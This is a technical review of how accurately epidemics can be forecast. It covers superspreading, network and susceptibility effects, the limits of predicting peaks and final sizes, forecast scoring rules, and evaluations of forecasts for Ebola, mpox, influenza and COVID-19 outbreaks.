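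The value of k can also change during an outbreak, even if the disease itself does not. In the simulated national epidemic of *Emerging dynamics from high-resolution spatial numerical epidemics*, all people had the same biology. At first, nearly every case infected close to R people. The numbers became more uneven later, only because the epidemic had advanced further in some places than in others. A k estimated late in one outbreak may therefore be wrong for the start of the next.

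### Contact networks and uneven susceptibility

The effect of superspreading on the size of an epidemic depends on why some people infect many others. If they shed more virus but everyone is equally likely to catch it, an epidemic with an R of 2 that takes off still infects about 80% of the population. If they meet more people, they are also more likely to catch the disease early. Once they have recovered, the remaining susceptible people have fewer contacts on average, so an epidemic with the same R infects fewer people overall.

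A network model includes this effect by giving each person a number of contacts and each contact a probability of transmission. Suppose the probability is 10% and the number of contacts follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 10, so that many people have few contacts and a few have dozens. A person chosen at random infects one other on average. But infection reaches people through their contacts, so it finds those with many contacts more often, and they have 20 further contacts on average. From the second generation onwards, R is 2. Let u be the extinction probability for a chain started by someone infected through a contact. In this network

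u = 1/(2 − u)²

which gives a u of 38%. For a first case chosen at random, the extinction probability is 1/(2 − u), or 62%.

The other 38% is the probability of a large epidemic. Boudreau and colleagues point out that if transmission can go either way along a contact, a large epidemic also infects 38% of the population. In a network with a Poisson number of contacts and the same R of 2, both figures are 80%. The uneven network makes a large epidemic about half as likely and half as large, even though the R estimated from early cases would be the same from the second generation onwards.

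Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond R0*, use this reasoning to predict outbreak sizes from contact-tracing data. They find that the predicted size of a new disease's outbreak varies greatly when nobody has measured how unevenly people infect others. Their method suits diseases where superspreading comes mostly from differences in the number of contacts. If it comes from biological differences instead, a low k makes an epidemic less likely but not smaller, and the network formula would underestimate its size.

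In Boudreau and colleagues' power-law networks, a few hubs have enormous numbers of contacts. If the hubs are extreme enough, there is no epidemic threshold, and any transmission probability above zero can produce an epidemic. This result assumes an infinite network, but real people can meet only a limited number of people in a week. The equations also assume that a person's contacts don't know one another, which is wrong for households and school classes. People in these groups share the same few contacts, so the outbreak runs out of new people to infect sooner.

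People also differ in how easily they catch a disease. *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* draws each person's susceptibility from a gamma distribution whose variance is twice the square of its mean. In the city of ten million with an R of 2, this moved the mean peak only from day 111 to day 106 but cut infections at the peak by about a million, from 1.53 million to about 590,000 by the paper's equations. The most susceptible people catch the disease first and those who remain are harder to infect, so the infection rate per infectious person falls in proportion to (S/N)³ instead of S/N. Growth stops when 2 × (S/N)³ equals 1, after 21% of the population has caught the disease, compared with 50% if everyone were equally susceptible. By the same equations, the epidemic infects 36% of the population in total instead of 80%.

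This assumption affects the height of the peak more than the growth rate did in the earlier example, where plausible values of r gave peaks between 1.16 and 1.89 million. More case counts from the first month will not show whether it holds, because both versions of the model grow in the same way while susceptible people are plentiful. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves more generally that, when the ordinary mean of susceptibility is fixed, early growth is the same whatever the distribution, and a uniform population has the largest final size. The result can reverse if the uniform population's susceptibility is below the mixed population's mean, because the two epidemics then have different values of R.

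Planners who assume uniform susceptibility are therefore using something close to a worst case for a given R. But subtracting a million infections based on a guessed distribution would be risky. The reduction also lasts only while the same people remain the most exposed. If people's social lives change from month to month, others become highly exposed in place of those who have recovered, and the epidemic can grow again.

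### Several towns

The single-time-shift theory applies to one well-mixed population. Barbour and Reinert showed that chance affects such an epidemic only through W. This remains true if travellers start several chains of infection on different dates, because all the chains draw on the same susceptible people and their sum behaves like one outbreak with one W.

Each town has its own susceptible people. It also has its own W and start date, and therefore its own time shift. The national curve is the sum of these shifted curves, so moving a single curve earlier or later cannot reproduce it.

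Two hypothetical towns of five million people each have one case on the same day, an R of 2 and a mean infectious period of seven days. If both outbreaks survive, there is a 24% chance that their peaks are more than two weeks apart. A gap of two weeks makes the combined peak about 14% lower than if the towns had peaked together, and a gap of 40 days makes it about 45% lower. Across several towns, early luck therefore affects the height of the national peak as well as its date, whereas in one large city it hardly affected the height.

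The date on which the second town's outbreak starts is also uncertain. Suppose that the town has no cases until travellers from the first bring the infection. The number of infectious travellers grows at the same rate, r, as the first town's outbreak. Even if that growth is perfectly smooth, the date on which a traveller starts a lasting outbreak has a standard deviation of 1.28/r, or 9 days, which is as much variation as chance produces within a town that starts with one case. Halving the number of travellers delays that date by only one doubling time, because by then twice as many people in the first town are infectious.

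A national projection therefore needs a separate random phase for each town, with travel linking the towns. Hospitals also need local dates, because some towns may be well past their peak, and others hardly started, when the national curve is near its peak.

### Transmission that changes

The switching method assumes that once an outbreak is large, it stays large until it runs out of susceptible people, but control measures can make it small again. Suppose an outbreak reaches 125 infectious people, the projection switches to deterministic equations, and restrictions then cut R from 2 to 0.8. With a mean infectious period of seven days, the equations give 7.2 infectious people after 100 days. If the restrictions then end and R returns to 2, the equations always produce a second wave.

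In the random model, the number infectious on day 100 also has a mean of 7.2, but its standard deviation is 7.8, and there is a 22% chance that nobody is infectious. Some of the remaining outbreaks die out soon after the restrictions end, so the chance of no second wave is 29%. The date of any second wave is also uncertain, because it again depends on chance events among a few people. A projection that includes strong control measures must therefore be able to switch back to the random model, as hybrid simulations do.

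Small errors in R matter most when R is near 1. With the same infectious period, the number of infectious people more than doubles in eight weeks if R is 1.1 and more than halves if R is 0.9. NECSI's *What models can and cannot tell us about COVID-19* concludes that refining a model's details is futile when nobody knows how strictly people will carry out an intervention.

*Epidemic Forecast Follies* (2023) shows how such errors build up in a simple simulation. One person is infected, R starts at 2.5, and authorities tighten controls in each period until R is below 1. Each tightening multiplies R by a factor that varies slightly around 0.95. The most likely final size is about 10,000 infections, but some runs end with a few thousand and others with more than ten million. Most runs last a similar time, so the variation comes from multiplying many slightly different values of R. The upper end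 is exaggerated because the simulation never runs out of susceptible people. In another scenario, the sizes reach 10¹², over a hundred times the number of people on Earth.

Random fluctuations in transmission have a similar effect on the date of the peak. AIP Publishing's *Modeling Improvements Promise Increased Accuracy for Epidemic Forecasting* (2021) describes a model of the Italian epidemic in which infection and recovery rates vary from day to day. The most likely peak was around day 55 (range 42 to 80) in a first wave with a high R, and around day 130, with a much wider range, in a second wave with a lower R. When growth is slow, fluctuations have more time to accumulate, and each one shifts the peak by more days because a 10% loss of infections takes longer to make up when r is small.

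The largest source of uncertainty depends on whether the epidemic is under control. In *Simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic on the social network of Slovenia* (2020), transmission parameters mattered most only while the epidemic was uncontrolled. When it was controlled and few people were infected, fixing the contact network and the initial infections reduced the uncertainty the most. A model that treats everyone as typical is least suitable in that case, because the outcome depends on which few people are infected and whom they meet.

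Some changes in transmission have causes that no early data could reveal. *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic* studied citrus canker, a disease of citrus trees, in residential areas around Miami, using the first three, six or nine months of data to predict the outbreak's course up to 18 months. Major weather events, which a forecaster could not have known about at the start, probably drove the later changes in transmission.

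Forecasts can change behaviour. According to *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, a forecast that underestimates the peak can lead to more infections at the peak, and one that overestimates it can lead to fewer. An alarming forecast may therefore look wrong afterwards because people acted on it.

### The final size of controlled outbreaks

Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, argued that precise forecasts of the final size of controlled outbreaks are often impossible, even for someone who knows every parameter exactly. In the simplest case, an SIR branching process starts with one infectious person and R is below 1 throughout. The mean number of people ever infected is 1/(1 − R), and the coefficient of variation, CV, satisfies

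CV² = R(1 + R)/(1 − R)

Drake suggests treating a forecast as reliable, in principle, if the coefficient of variation (CV) is below 1. This requires an R below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which means that infectious people must recover or enter isolation at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others. Few control programmes achieve that. With an R of 0.8, an outbreak infects five people on average, with a standard deviation of 13.

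Drake also considered outbreaks that grow until an intervention brings R down to 0.5. Before the intervention, R was 2 in one example and about 1.1 in the other. The CV was above 1 in both and rose with the delay before the intervention. With an R of 2, it levelled off after 15 to 20 days. The limit W explains why. After a long enough delay, the final size is proportional to W, whose CV is √[(R + 1)/(R − 1)], or 1.7 for an R of 2. For an R of 1.1 it is about 4.5, but the slower growth means that an outbreak would take several times as long to approach that value. Slow outbreaks are therefore smaller on average but harder to predict in relative terms. (One sentence in the paper gives them the lower CV, which contradicts its own results.)

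Chance hardly affects the size of a large uncontrolled epidemic, because the epidemic ends only when too few susceptible people remain. Chance matters much more when an intervention stops the outbreak on a fixed day, because by then the outbreak may have caused anywhere from a few cases to thousands.

Drake's limits apply to forecasts that start from a single case. If n people are infectious when the forecast begins and R is already below 1, the CV is smaller by a factor of √n. With 50 infectious people and an R of 0.8, the outbreak would infect 250 people on average, including the first 50, with a CV of 38%. By then the value of R matters more than chance, since the expected total is 167 if R is 0.7 and 500 if R is 0.9. Early isolation lowers R, which makes the outbreak smaller and its size easier to predict.

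### Parameter sets that agree early and diverge later

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) state in *Predictability* that nobody can forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still growing. They extend the SIR model with a group of confined people, who cannot catch the disease. Susceptible people enter confinement at one rate and leave at another. If few enough leave, confinement brings the epidemic under control. Otherwise it only slows the growth, and infections keep rising until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it. Growth slows in both situations, so a slowdown does not show that the peak is near.

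Projections from two parameter sets can stay close for weeks before they diverge. In Castro and colleagues' typical estimates for Spain, 6.2% of susceptible people enter confinement each day and 0.7% of confined people leave it. If only the second rate changes, to 0.2%, then by their formula the number of infectious people differs by only 8% after 18 days, which ordinary reporting errors could hide. The difference grows to a factor of 2.6 after 60 days and a factor of 6 after 90 days. With the 0.2% rate, the number peaks on day 62, when it is still growing with the 0.7% rate.

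Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools had closed. The model matched past cases well but gave only a 26% probability that the existing measures would produce a peak. On 30 March the government also closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, and infections peaked around 18 April. The forecast did not include this closure, so the peak does not show that it was wrong. Even with data from after the peak, the estimated date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 had a range of about three months.

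Castro and colleagues then fitted the model to artificial data without any errors, again got widely diverging curves, and concluded that better data would not solve the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because exact records of infections and recoveries from a known model of this kind would, in principle, determine all its parameters. The remaining spread must come from the fit, which allows for errors in the data and uses an approximate solution of the equations. They also generated the artificial data with a removal rate of 2.1% per day (a mean infectious period of 48 days) and an initial R of 20. These values probably reflect how long official records listed people as active cases. Castro and colleagues accept that such parameters need not match measurable quantities, but separate evidence on the infectious period or on how many people leave home could still rule out many of the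 diverging curves. They mention mobile-phone locations as one possible source of such evidence.

Manrubia, in *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, contrasts epidemics with a solar eclipse on 26 April 3000, which astronomers can already predict. Castro and colleagues compare epidemics with the weather, where tiny differences in today's conditions lead to completely different outcomes, but they note that epidemics are not chaotic. If r is 1/7 per day, for example, a 5% error in the current number of infectious people shifts the epidemic curve by about eight hours, and the shift does not grow. Errors in the parameters have a more lasting effect on the forecast. Data can reduce those errors, but nobody can measure a policy that a government has yet to choose.

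Later theoretical work supports the more moderate part of the argument. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically why it is hard to estimate the parameters of even the simple SIR model from noisy observations made well before the peak. *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models* (Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, 2024) keeps the parameters fixed and calculates the effect of chance alone. The number of infectious people is most uncertain around the peak and least at the beginning and end. Rojas-Venegas and colleagues conclude that chance limits early forecasts of both the height and the date of the peak.

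The SIR calculations use a population of only 100 because larger ones need too much computer memory. In a large city, the numbers on a given day would still vary most around the peak, but mainly because some outbreaks peak earlier than others.

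## How accurate have early outbreak forecasts been?

Forecasts of real outbreaks have often been useful one or two weeks ahead, but many became unreliable by the third or fourth week. Forecasts of the peak have been worse, and one predicted more weekly influenza cases than there are people in Japan. Most of these forecasts started after hundreds or thousands of people had fallen ill, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are from the first few cases, when chance matters most.

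### Coverage, the interval score and the CRPS

Coverage is the share of observed outcomes that fall inside a forecast's stated interval. Good 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes. Coverage alone is a poor test, because an interval from zero to the whole population would always contain the outcome. Measuring coverage also takes many forecasts. Even if each 95% interval has exactly a 95% chance of containing the outcome, 20 independent forecasts have a 26% chance of including two or more misses. Weekly forecasts of the same outbreak overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts.

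The interval score adds a penalty for width. Suppose that a forecaster gives an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. The score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

and lower is better. For a 50% interval, α is 0.5, so each case outside the interval costs four points. For a 95% interval it costs 40.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, assesses the whole distribution instead of one interval. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and x is the outcome, then

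CRPS = E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second subtracts part of the forecast's spread, so forecasters score best on average when they state their real uncertainty. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

Consider two forecasts of next week's cases. Forecast A gives equal probabilities to 20, 40, 60 and 80 cases, with a 50% interval from 30 to 70. Forecast B gives equal probabilities to 90, 150, 210 and 270, with a 50% interval from 120 to 240. The actual number is 100, so both intervals miss. A's interval score is the interval's width, 40, plus 4 times the 30 cases by which the outcome exceeds its upper limit, for a total of 160. A's CRPS is the average distance between its values and the outcome, 50, minus half the average difference between two independent draws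 from A, 25/2, which gives 37.5. The table also shows the scores after taking logarithms of the forecast values and the outcome.

| Score (lower is better) | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Interval score | 160 | 200 |
| CRPS | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| Interval score, log scale | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| CRPS, log scale | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The middle of A's forecast is 50 cases and the middle of B's is 180, while the true number is 100. A scores better on the ordinary scale because it is off by 50 cases and B by 80. On a log scale, predicting half the true number is as bad as predicting twice as many, so B scores slightly better because its forecast is only 1.8 times the true number.

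The log scale also changes which weeks and places count most. On the ordinary scale, a 10% error adds a penalty of 10 points in a week with 100 cases and 1,000 points in a week with 10,000, so a few large outbreaks can determine the ranking of all the forecasters. The log scale has another advantage for early forecasts, because an error in the growth rate r produces the same log-scale error however many people are infected. If r is wrong by 0.03 per day, the log-scale error after two weeks is 0.42. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so forecasters usually add 1 to every count first, which affects the scores when there are very few cases.

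Large forecasting projects often collect a median and several intervals instead of a full distribution. They combine these into a weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. (The formula that Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, print for it gives nearly twice the usual value when there are many intervals. Rankings stay the same, but the numbers are not comparable with those from other studies.)

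### Comparisons with simulations

Researchers can test a forecasting method on outbreaks simulated with the model it is based on, outbreaks simulated with a different model, or real outbreaks. Agreement with simulations of the same model shows that the mathematics and the program are right. Simulations of a different model can also show how well the method works when its assumptions are wrong and the data are poor. Only real outbreaks include all the factors that the designers of a simulation did not think of.

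The switching and time-shift methods have mainly passed the first of these checks. This is good evidence that a forecaster who knows R and the infectivity profile can correctly calculate the peak date, but it doesn't show how often a real epidemic's peak would fall inside the calculated window.

Boudreau and St-Onge's forecasts had good coverage on synthetic outbreaks, but they used the correct latent period, infectious period and share of cases reported, which a health department would not know for a new disease.

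### Artificial Ebola epidemics

*The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a harder test. In late 2015, eight teams forecast four artificial Ebola epidemics that the organisers had generated with a detailed model of Liberia's households, hospitals and control measures. The teams received a nearly complete list of patients in scenario 1, but the data became poorer in scenarios 2 and 3. In scenario 4, they also had little information about control measures, which failed to stop the epidemic. Without knowing what control measures would follow, the teams made forecasts on five dates in each scenario: two while cases were rising, one near the peak and two during the decline.

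The table shows the average percentage error in forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. The autoregressive model predicts each week's count from the previous three weeks' counts.

| Forecast | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | 24% | 48% | 63% | 24% | 40% |
| Mean of the teams' forecasts | 13% | 39% | 51% | 16% | 30% |
| Weighted mean | 9% | 40% | 46% | 13% | 27% |
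| Autoregressive model | 31% | 37% | 124% | 35% | 57% |

Averaging the teams' forecasts worked well overall, although the autoregressive model did slightly better in scenario 2. After the challenge, the organisers added a weighted mean, which gives more weight to teams that had been accurate on earlier dates. The simple mean is therefore a fairer guide to what a health ministry could have used at the time. More complex models were no more accurate, and the best short-term forecasts came from models with few parameters, fitted only to recent weeks. Estimates of the final outbreak size made just before the peak were within 20% of the true value.

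According to Viboud and colleagues, all the teams predicted scenario 4 poorly, but the percentage errors for that scenario are among the lowest in the table. The choice of measure may explain part of this discrepancy. The autoregressive model's percentage error there was 35%, but its R², which is close to 1 for a good forecast, was −3.5. R² depends on squared errors in the number of cases, so a few bad forecasts in the weeks with the most cases can lower it sharply.

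These errors are for central estimates only, and they average over forecasts made during growth and easier ones made during the decline. One of the teams, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2016), also checked the intervals of its county forecasts for scenario 1, up to ten weeks ahead, in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*. The 95% intervals contained about 95% of outcomes at every horizon. The 50% intervals were too wide, containing 50 to 60% of outcomes at the shortest horizons and more than 70% at ten weeks. The model also increasingly overestimated cases at longer horizons, and at ten weeks fewer than 40% of outcomes were above the median forecast.

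This model allowed the transmission rate to vary and included reporting noise, but left out demographic randomness. Its forecasts were poor just before peaks and in counties with very few cases, such as Sinoe. Funk and colleagues suggest that including demographic randomness might have made the Sinoe forecasts more reliable.

### One to four weeks ahead in real outbreaks

The same group also forecast the real Ebola epidemic in West Africa, where the versions of the model with demographic randomness did worse. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) evaluated weekly forecasts for the Western Area of Sierra Leone from August 2014 to early 2015. It covered 24 forecasts at one week ahead and 21 at four weeks.

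The study used a stricter test than the coverage of a single interval. If forecasts state their uncertainty correctly, about a tenth of outcomes should fall below the forecasts' 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. A low p-value from this test means that chance alone would rarely spread the outcomes so unevenly. For the best version of the model, the p-value was 0.26 one week ahead, 0.14 at two weeks, 0.03 at three and below 0.01 at four. Forecasts up to two weeks ahead therefore passed, although with so few forecasts the test could easily miss a moderate error in their stated uncertainty.

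Funk and colleagues compared this version with three simpler models. The table shows the average CRPS, in its version for whole numbers of cases.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission model with a varying rate, best version | 31 | 50 | 81 |
| Autoregressive model | 31 | 43 | 53 |
| No change from the current week | 35 | 48 | 60 |
| Deterministic model with a constant rate | 97 | 120 | 160 |

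By two weeks ahead, forecasts that assumed no change scored slightly better than the transmission model. But their intervals were much too narrow, and they failed the percentile test even one week ahead. Funk and colleagues recommend rejecting models that fail this test before comparing scores. Doing so makes sense for someone planning hospital beds, who needs to know how likely a very bad week is. For a central estimate two or three weeks ahead, the simpler forecasts were at least as good as the transmission model's.

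The deterministic model performed by far the worst because it kept R constant, while the estimated R fell from 2.9 in August to 0.3 in February. The best transmission model could follow this fall in past data but projected no further decline in R. In its three-week-ahead forecasts, an average of about 65% of the probability was above the actual number of cases.

All eight versions that added chance to future cases failed the percentile test at every horizon. This is surprising, since demographic randomness is real, but these versions also added reporting noise, and the comparison can't separate their effects. For an outbreak with an R of 2 and 100 infectious people, the formula gives demographic randomness a standard deviation of only 14% over a week, so reporting noise is a more likely cause of the failures. The result is not a good reason to leave out demographic randomness when only five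 people are infectious.

The version that Funk and colleagues published during the epidemic was among those that failed, with a p-value of 0.02 at one week. They chose the best of 16 versions afterwards, so its performance looks somewhat better than a forecaster could have expected. But they point out that the ranking hardly changed over time, so checking past forecasts during the epidemic would have identified the better version early. More than half of the evaluation period came before they began publishing forecasts on 28 November 2014.

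For mpox, a viral disease that spread to many new countries in 2022, Bleichrodt, Dahal and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time forecasting the trajectory of monkeypox outbreaks*, made forecasts every week from late July to mid-October. They fitted growth curves to the latest ten weeks of cases in seven countries and worldwide, without modelling who infects whom. The basic curve is

dC/dt = rCᵖ(1 − C/K)

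where C is the total number of cases so far and K its final value. When p is 1, early growth is exponential, and smaller values make it slower. An epidemic can be the sum of two such curves.

Bleichrodt and colleagues had enough later data to check eight forecasts for each place, all with a four-week horizon. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the reported number.

| Place | Best-fitting model | Unweighted average of the best two |
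|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 69% | 75% |
| Canada | 88% | 88% |
| England | 91% | 91% |
| France | 88% | 91% |
| Germany | 100% | 97% |
| Spain | 100% | 100% |
| United States, Our World in Data | 72% | 94% |
| United States, CDC data | 56% | 75% |
| World | 84% | 94% |

Average coverage is 83% for the best-fitting model and 89% for the combination, so the intervals were too narrow. Coverage was lowest in the early forecasts. In Canada, England, France and Germany, the early intervals contained one to three of the four weekly counts, while later ones usually contained all four. The method assumes errors of the same size in every week, which probably made the intervals too narrow while cases were rising and wider than necessary afterwards. The two American rows show that the source of the data can matter as much as the choice of model.

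The study's weighted average gave exactly the same results as the best-fitting model. With only ten data points, the formula for the weights penalises a second curve so heavily that its squared error would need to be over 200 times smaller for it to receive an equal weight. A simple average avoided this problem and improved coverage in five of the nine rows.

*Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* extends the comparison to February 2023, with 1,008 forecasts from each model. The same kind of growth curve most often had the smallest squared error. The team that issued the original forecasts also wrote the published version, *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The World Health Organization had declared mpox a global emergency by late July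 2022, and most of the evaluation covers the outbreak's decline.

### Forecasts up to the peak

*Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model* tested a branching model on weekly estimates from 4,800 hospitals and clinics during the 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan. The model had a fixed generation interval of 2.7 days and two unknowns, R and the number of people initially susceptible. It used the data up to week 15, 18, 21 or 24 to forecast the rest of the epidemic, which peaked in week 21.

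| Forecast made in | Estimated R | Estimated number susceptible | Forecast total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 15 | 1.14 | 11.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Week 18 | 1.18 | 39 million | 11 million |
| Week 21 (peak) | 1.15 | 75 million | 18.3 million |
| Week 24 | 1.15 | 72 million | 17.5 million |

The actual total was 20.3 million cases. (For week 18, the paper's table gives 57 million, which is more than the number of susceptible people. The 11 million comes from the paper's own formula and fits its statement that this forecast was too low.)

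All four estimates of R were close to 1.13, the value from the complete epidemic. The week-15 forecast failed because cases were still growing almost exponentially, and exponential growth gives hardly any information about when susceptible people will run out. The model therefore estimated a susceptible population nearly a hundred times Japan's total population and a peak of at least 230 million cases a week. Limiting the susceptible population to Japan's actual population reduced the average error by a factor of more than 200.

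From the peak onwards, all later counts fell inside the 95% intervals, but these intervals should contain more than 95% of outcomes, because the study calculated one for each of 1,000 parameter sets and used the lowest and highest limits. The test also ignored reporting delays and used data collected over the whole epidemic, which would have made forecasting easier than it was in 2009.

Some very large misses were conditional projections rather than strict forecasts. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, caused about 28,000 reported cases. The international response made the projection's main assumption false, so the difference doesn't measure forecasting error. But Funk and colleagues note that most forecasts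 made during that epidemic were also too high.

Statistical models that extrapolate recent trends have a similar problem near a peak, because they don't account for the depletion of susceptible people. Gibson and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each forecast by a factor that falls as predicted cases accumulate. They set the strength of the correction by checking which value would have improved past forecasts. In tests on US COVID-19 hospital admissions, the correction reduced the average error of three simple models by about 10%, and by 21% during the large Omicron wave of early 2022. For influenza, the reductions were 20% overall and 26% during the main winter wave.

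The correction has no effect in the early phase of a new epidemic. In a simulated example, its estimated strength stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow. As in Japan, the early case counts contained no information about the coming peak.

### Early luck in Washington State

In *Charting the spatial dynamics of early SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Washington state*, Brett, Bansal and Rohani (2023) examined whether the effects of early chance events were detectable in a real epidemic's later course. They fitted a random transmission model to weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in five counties around Seattle from January 2020 to January 2021. The model included commuting between counties and an R that changed with control measures and behaviour.

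The researchers then ran 50,000 simulations from the week of 12 January 2020, when Washington detected its first case. Throughout the epidemic, the average simulation had fewer hospital admissions than actually occurred, and the real numbers were in the upper tail of the simulated distribution. By the start of lockdown, the real outbreak was about twice as large as the average simulation in King County, which contains Seattle, and three times as large in neighbouring Snohomish County.

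Brett and colleagues took the simulation that best matched the real data and started new ones from its state in the week of 9 February. The new simulations varied much less than the earlier ones, and their average fitted the data. Most of the lasting effects of chance had therefore arisen in the first four weeks of transmission, as the theory predicts.

With an early R of about 2.6 and seven days between infections, cases double every five days. The real outbreak was therefore about five days ahead of the average in King County and eight days ahead in Snohomish. This did not require extraordinary luck, since in a simple branching process with the same R and Poisson-distributed infections, about one in ten outbreaks from a single case grow to at least twice the average size.

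The study does not test forecasting, because Brett and colleagues estimated the parameters from the whole year of data and chose the simulated state for the restart because that simulation matched what happened later. Nobody could have made that choice in February 2020. Sustained transmission in Washington was not discovered until the end of that month.

The size of the lead also depends on when the outbreak began. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus behind it arrived around 1 February, although mid-January is possible. Brett and colleagues favour an undetected arrival in mid-January, because starting the model in the week of 26 January makes the data over 2,000 times less probable and requires about eight imported infections a week for the best fit. Their simulations from a single later arrival also fell short of the real outbreak, so a fast start is needed to explain it even if the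 virus arrived later.

### Forecasts and evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) compares mathematical models' and human experts' forecasts of where Ebola would spread in the epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The forecasts were about equally good overall, but the experts were slightly more inclined to predict that a small number of cases would persist. This kind of error matters in a small outbreak, where the main question is often whether transmission will stop.

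In October 2026, Boudreau and St-Onge published a trial of their branching model on influenza in California. They fitted it to hospital admissions from October and November 2024, using the figures available at the end of November, which excluded later corrections that no forecaster would have had at the time. They then compared its forecasts for December with the figures as revised by April 2026. One month in one state is too little to measure coverage.

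Subedi and colleagues already knew the final number of cases when they simulated the hantavirus outbreak on the MV Hondius, so their results don't show how well anyone could have predicted that number from the first seven cases.

The Bundibugyo outbreaks of 2026 show how hard a longer forecast would have been. Between 6 June and 2 December, reported cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo doubled every 39 days on average. An error of 0.01 per day in the average growth rate would have made a forecast over those 179 days wrong by a factor of six, compared with only 15% for a two-week forecast.

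Suppose a forecast in early June had given Uganda's smaller outbreak a 40% chance of stopping within weeks. New cases did then stop, but that one outcome would not be enough to judge whether 40% was right. Testing such probabilities requires forecasts for many small outbreaks, including those that die out before they attract much attention.

### Machine learning on simulated outbreaks

Simulations can supply thousands of small outbreaks with known outcomes. In *Deep learning framework for predicting stochastic take-off and die-out of early spreading*, He and Jia (2025) trained neural networks on simulated outbreaks to predict which would become large. Their main model uses the network of people infected so far and how it has grown. A second version is first trained on a wide range of simulated outbreaks, then adapted to a particular disease and contact network using a smaller set of examples.

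The table shows the results from the shortest observation periods. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen outbreak that takes off than to a randomly chosen one that dies out. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Measles, contact network | Measles, airline network | COVID-19, contact network | COVID-19, airline network |
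|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at five cases | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neural network using case counts | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Neural network using the infection network | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The same approach with broader training | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The best model clearly beat the alarm, but the neural network that used only case counts did worse than the alarm in three of the four tests. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing who is connected to whom. Health departments rarely have this information early in an outbreak unless contact tracing is unusually complete.

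The alarm is also a weak baseline because it gives only a yes or no, so it treats an outbreak with six cases the same as one with 60. Ranking outbreaks by their number of cases would probably have scored higher. He and Jia did not compare their models with a mechanistic forecast such as the branching-process extinction probability, which falls with every additional infectious person and takes almost no computation.

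AUC measures only how well a model ranks outbreaks by risk. If a model halved all its predicted risks, its AUC would stay the same, but a health department relying on those risks would be badly misled. The CRPS would reflect the error, since for a yes-or-no outcome it equals the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the outbreak takes off and 0 if it dies out). A useful next step would be to score the neural networks and the extinction formula this way on the same real clusters, using only the cases that health departments knew about at the time.
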